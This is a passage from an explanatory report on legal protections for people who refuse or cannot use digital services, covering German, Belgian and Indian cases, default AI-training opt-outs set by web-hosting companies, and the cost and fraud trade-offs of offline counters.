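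In Germany, the campaign group Digitalcourage wants the constitution to protect people who don't use digital services from being disadvantaged. German courts have already used the GDPR to help some people who refuse. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, used to require an email address or mobile number from anyone buying its cheapest tickets, even at a counter. In July 2025 a higher court in Frankfurt ruled this unlawful, because the railway did not need the data to carry passengers and customers had little choice but to agree. These customers were willing to pay and travel like everyone else, so the remedy cost the railway little.

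In Brussels, literacy groups and other associations protested when the regional government planned to put all its services online. The resulting law, passed in January 2024, also guarantees contact in person, by telephone and by post. The associations thought the guarantee too weak and challenged the law in Belgium's Constitutional Court. Most of the people they represent struggle with digital services rather than refuse them, but a staffed counter would also serve people who refuse.

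India's Supreme Court set the most detailed conditions in its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, the country's identity system. It upheld the system by four votes to one and let the government require it for welfare benefits and tax returns. It struck down the rules requiring people to link Aadhaar to their bank accounts and mobile phones, and the provision that let private companies demand it by contract. Schools could not require it for admission. No child could lose a benefit for lacking an Aadhaar number, and children enrolled by their parents could leave the system as adults. The court also accepted the government's assurance that people whose fingerprint checks failed could prove their identity in other ways.

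The judgment therefore protected people who refused Aadhaar when they used a bank, but not when they collected rations. People without an Aadhaar number could generally use other documents to claim benefits only while they were applying for a number. In 2019 Parliament partly reversed the protection at banks by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with a customer's consent, though they must also accept other identification.

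The court's conditions have not reliably produced a manual override for people who fail a check, as the face scans for mothers' food rations show. Kishwar and Goyal want the government to suspend mandatory scanning wherever it shuts people out, and to create offline entitlements and legal remedies before fully enforcing the requirement. A woman who leaves a childcare center without food can hardly be expected to bring a constitutional case, so a rule requiring workers to hand over the food first and check her identity later would help her more.

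### How defaults decide who opts out

Few people may benefit from a right to refuse if they have to exercise it themselves. *Who sets the consent signal?* measured this across 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. A site can opt out of AI training by adding a line to a file that web crawlers read. Some companies that host online shops add the line by default, while others require the owner to turn on a setting.

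| Company | How the opt-out works | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | On unless the owner changes it | 95% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | On unless the owner changes it | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare, all five countries | Owner must switch it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Owner must switch it on | 0.2% |

The change at Shoptet seems to have been sudden. Archived copies show the line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without that one company's setting, the share of Czech sites opting out would fall from 3.8 percent to 0.8 percent.

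The companies have different customers, so the default may not explain the entire gap, but a gap this large is hard to explain without it. The study concerns websites, not individuals. A shop owner who leaves the setting alone may not care whether an AI developer reads her product descriptions, but would care more about her medical records. Still, in the research on medical consent, far more patients also took part when they were included by default.

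One company's default can also affect people who have no website. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidance that would steer developers away from such sites. If developers followed it, a customer whose name appears in a shop's reviews would gain some protection from a setting that neither she nor the shop owner chose.

Defaults also change what a refusal reveals. When most people are opted out automatically, an official or insurer learns almost nothing from someone's being opted out, and the people who opt in stand out instead. A protective default is therefore especially valuable to anyone who fears suspicion, but it does not prevent unraveling if people with good records still gain by opting in.

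Lawmakers have mostly not set protective defaults for individuals. From January 2027, California will require web browsers to include a setting that lets users tell every site not to sell or share their data, but users will have to switch it on. The European Commission proposed making websites obey similar browser signals, but the member states deleted this requirement from their version of the text.

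### The cost of a second route

A staffed counter costs money even when few people use it. Suppose a public office serves 200,000 people a year, and keeping a counter for the 2 percent who won't or can't use its website costs $300,000. Spread over everyone the office serves, that is $1.50 each. If only the 4,000 people at the counter paid, the fee would be $75, and many would use the website after all or go without the service. A law can make refusal affordable by spreading the cost, but then people who use the website subsidize those who don't. The subsidy is easier to justify when the counter also serves people with disabilities or no phone, and when it keeps working while the computers are down.

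Fraud is a more serious objection. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, when states were paying claims quickly and often checking identity poorly. If an office tightens its digital checks, fraudsters may apply at the counter instead.

Suppose 1 in 20 of the office's 4,000 yearly claims at the counter is false, compared with 1 in 200 of its 196,000 online claims. The counter would receive 200 false claims a year and the website 980. Closing the counter would stop at most 200 false claims and turn away 3,800 honest people. Checking documents at the counter and examining a random sample of claims more closely would probably be a better use of the money. Andhra Pradesh reduced welfare theft while keeping a manual route. But if false claims were for large sums, or the counter attracted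 organized gangs, the office might reasonably require an appointment and stronger proof of identity from everyone who used the counter.
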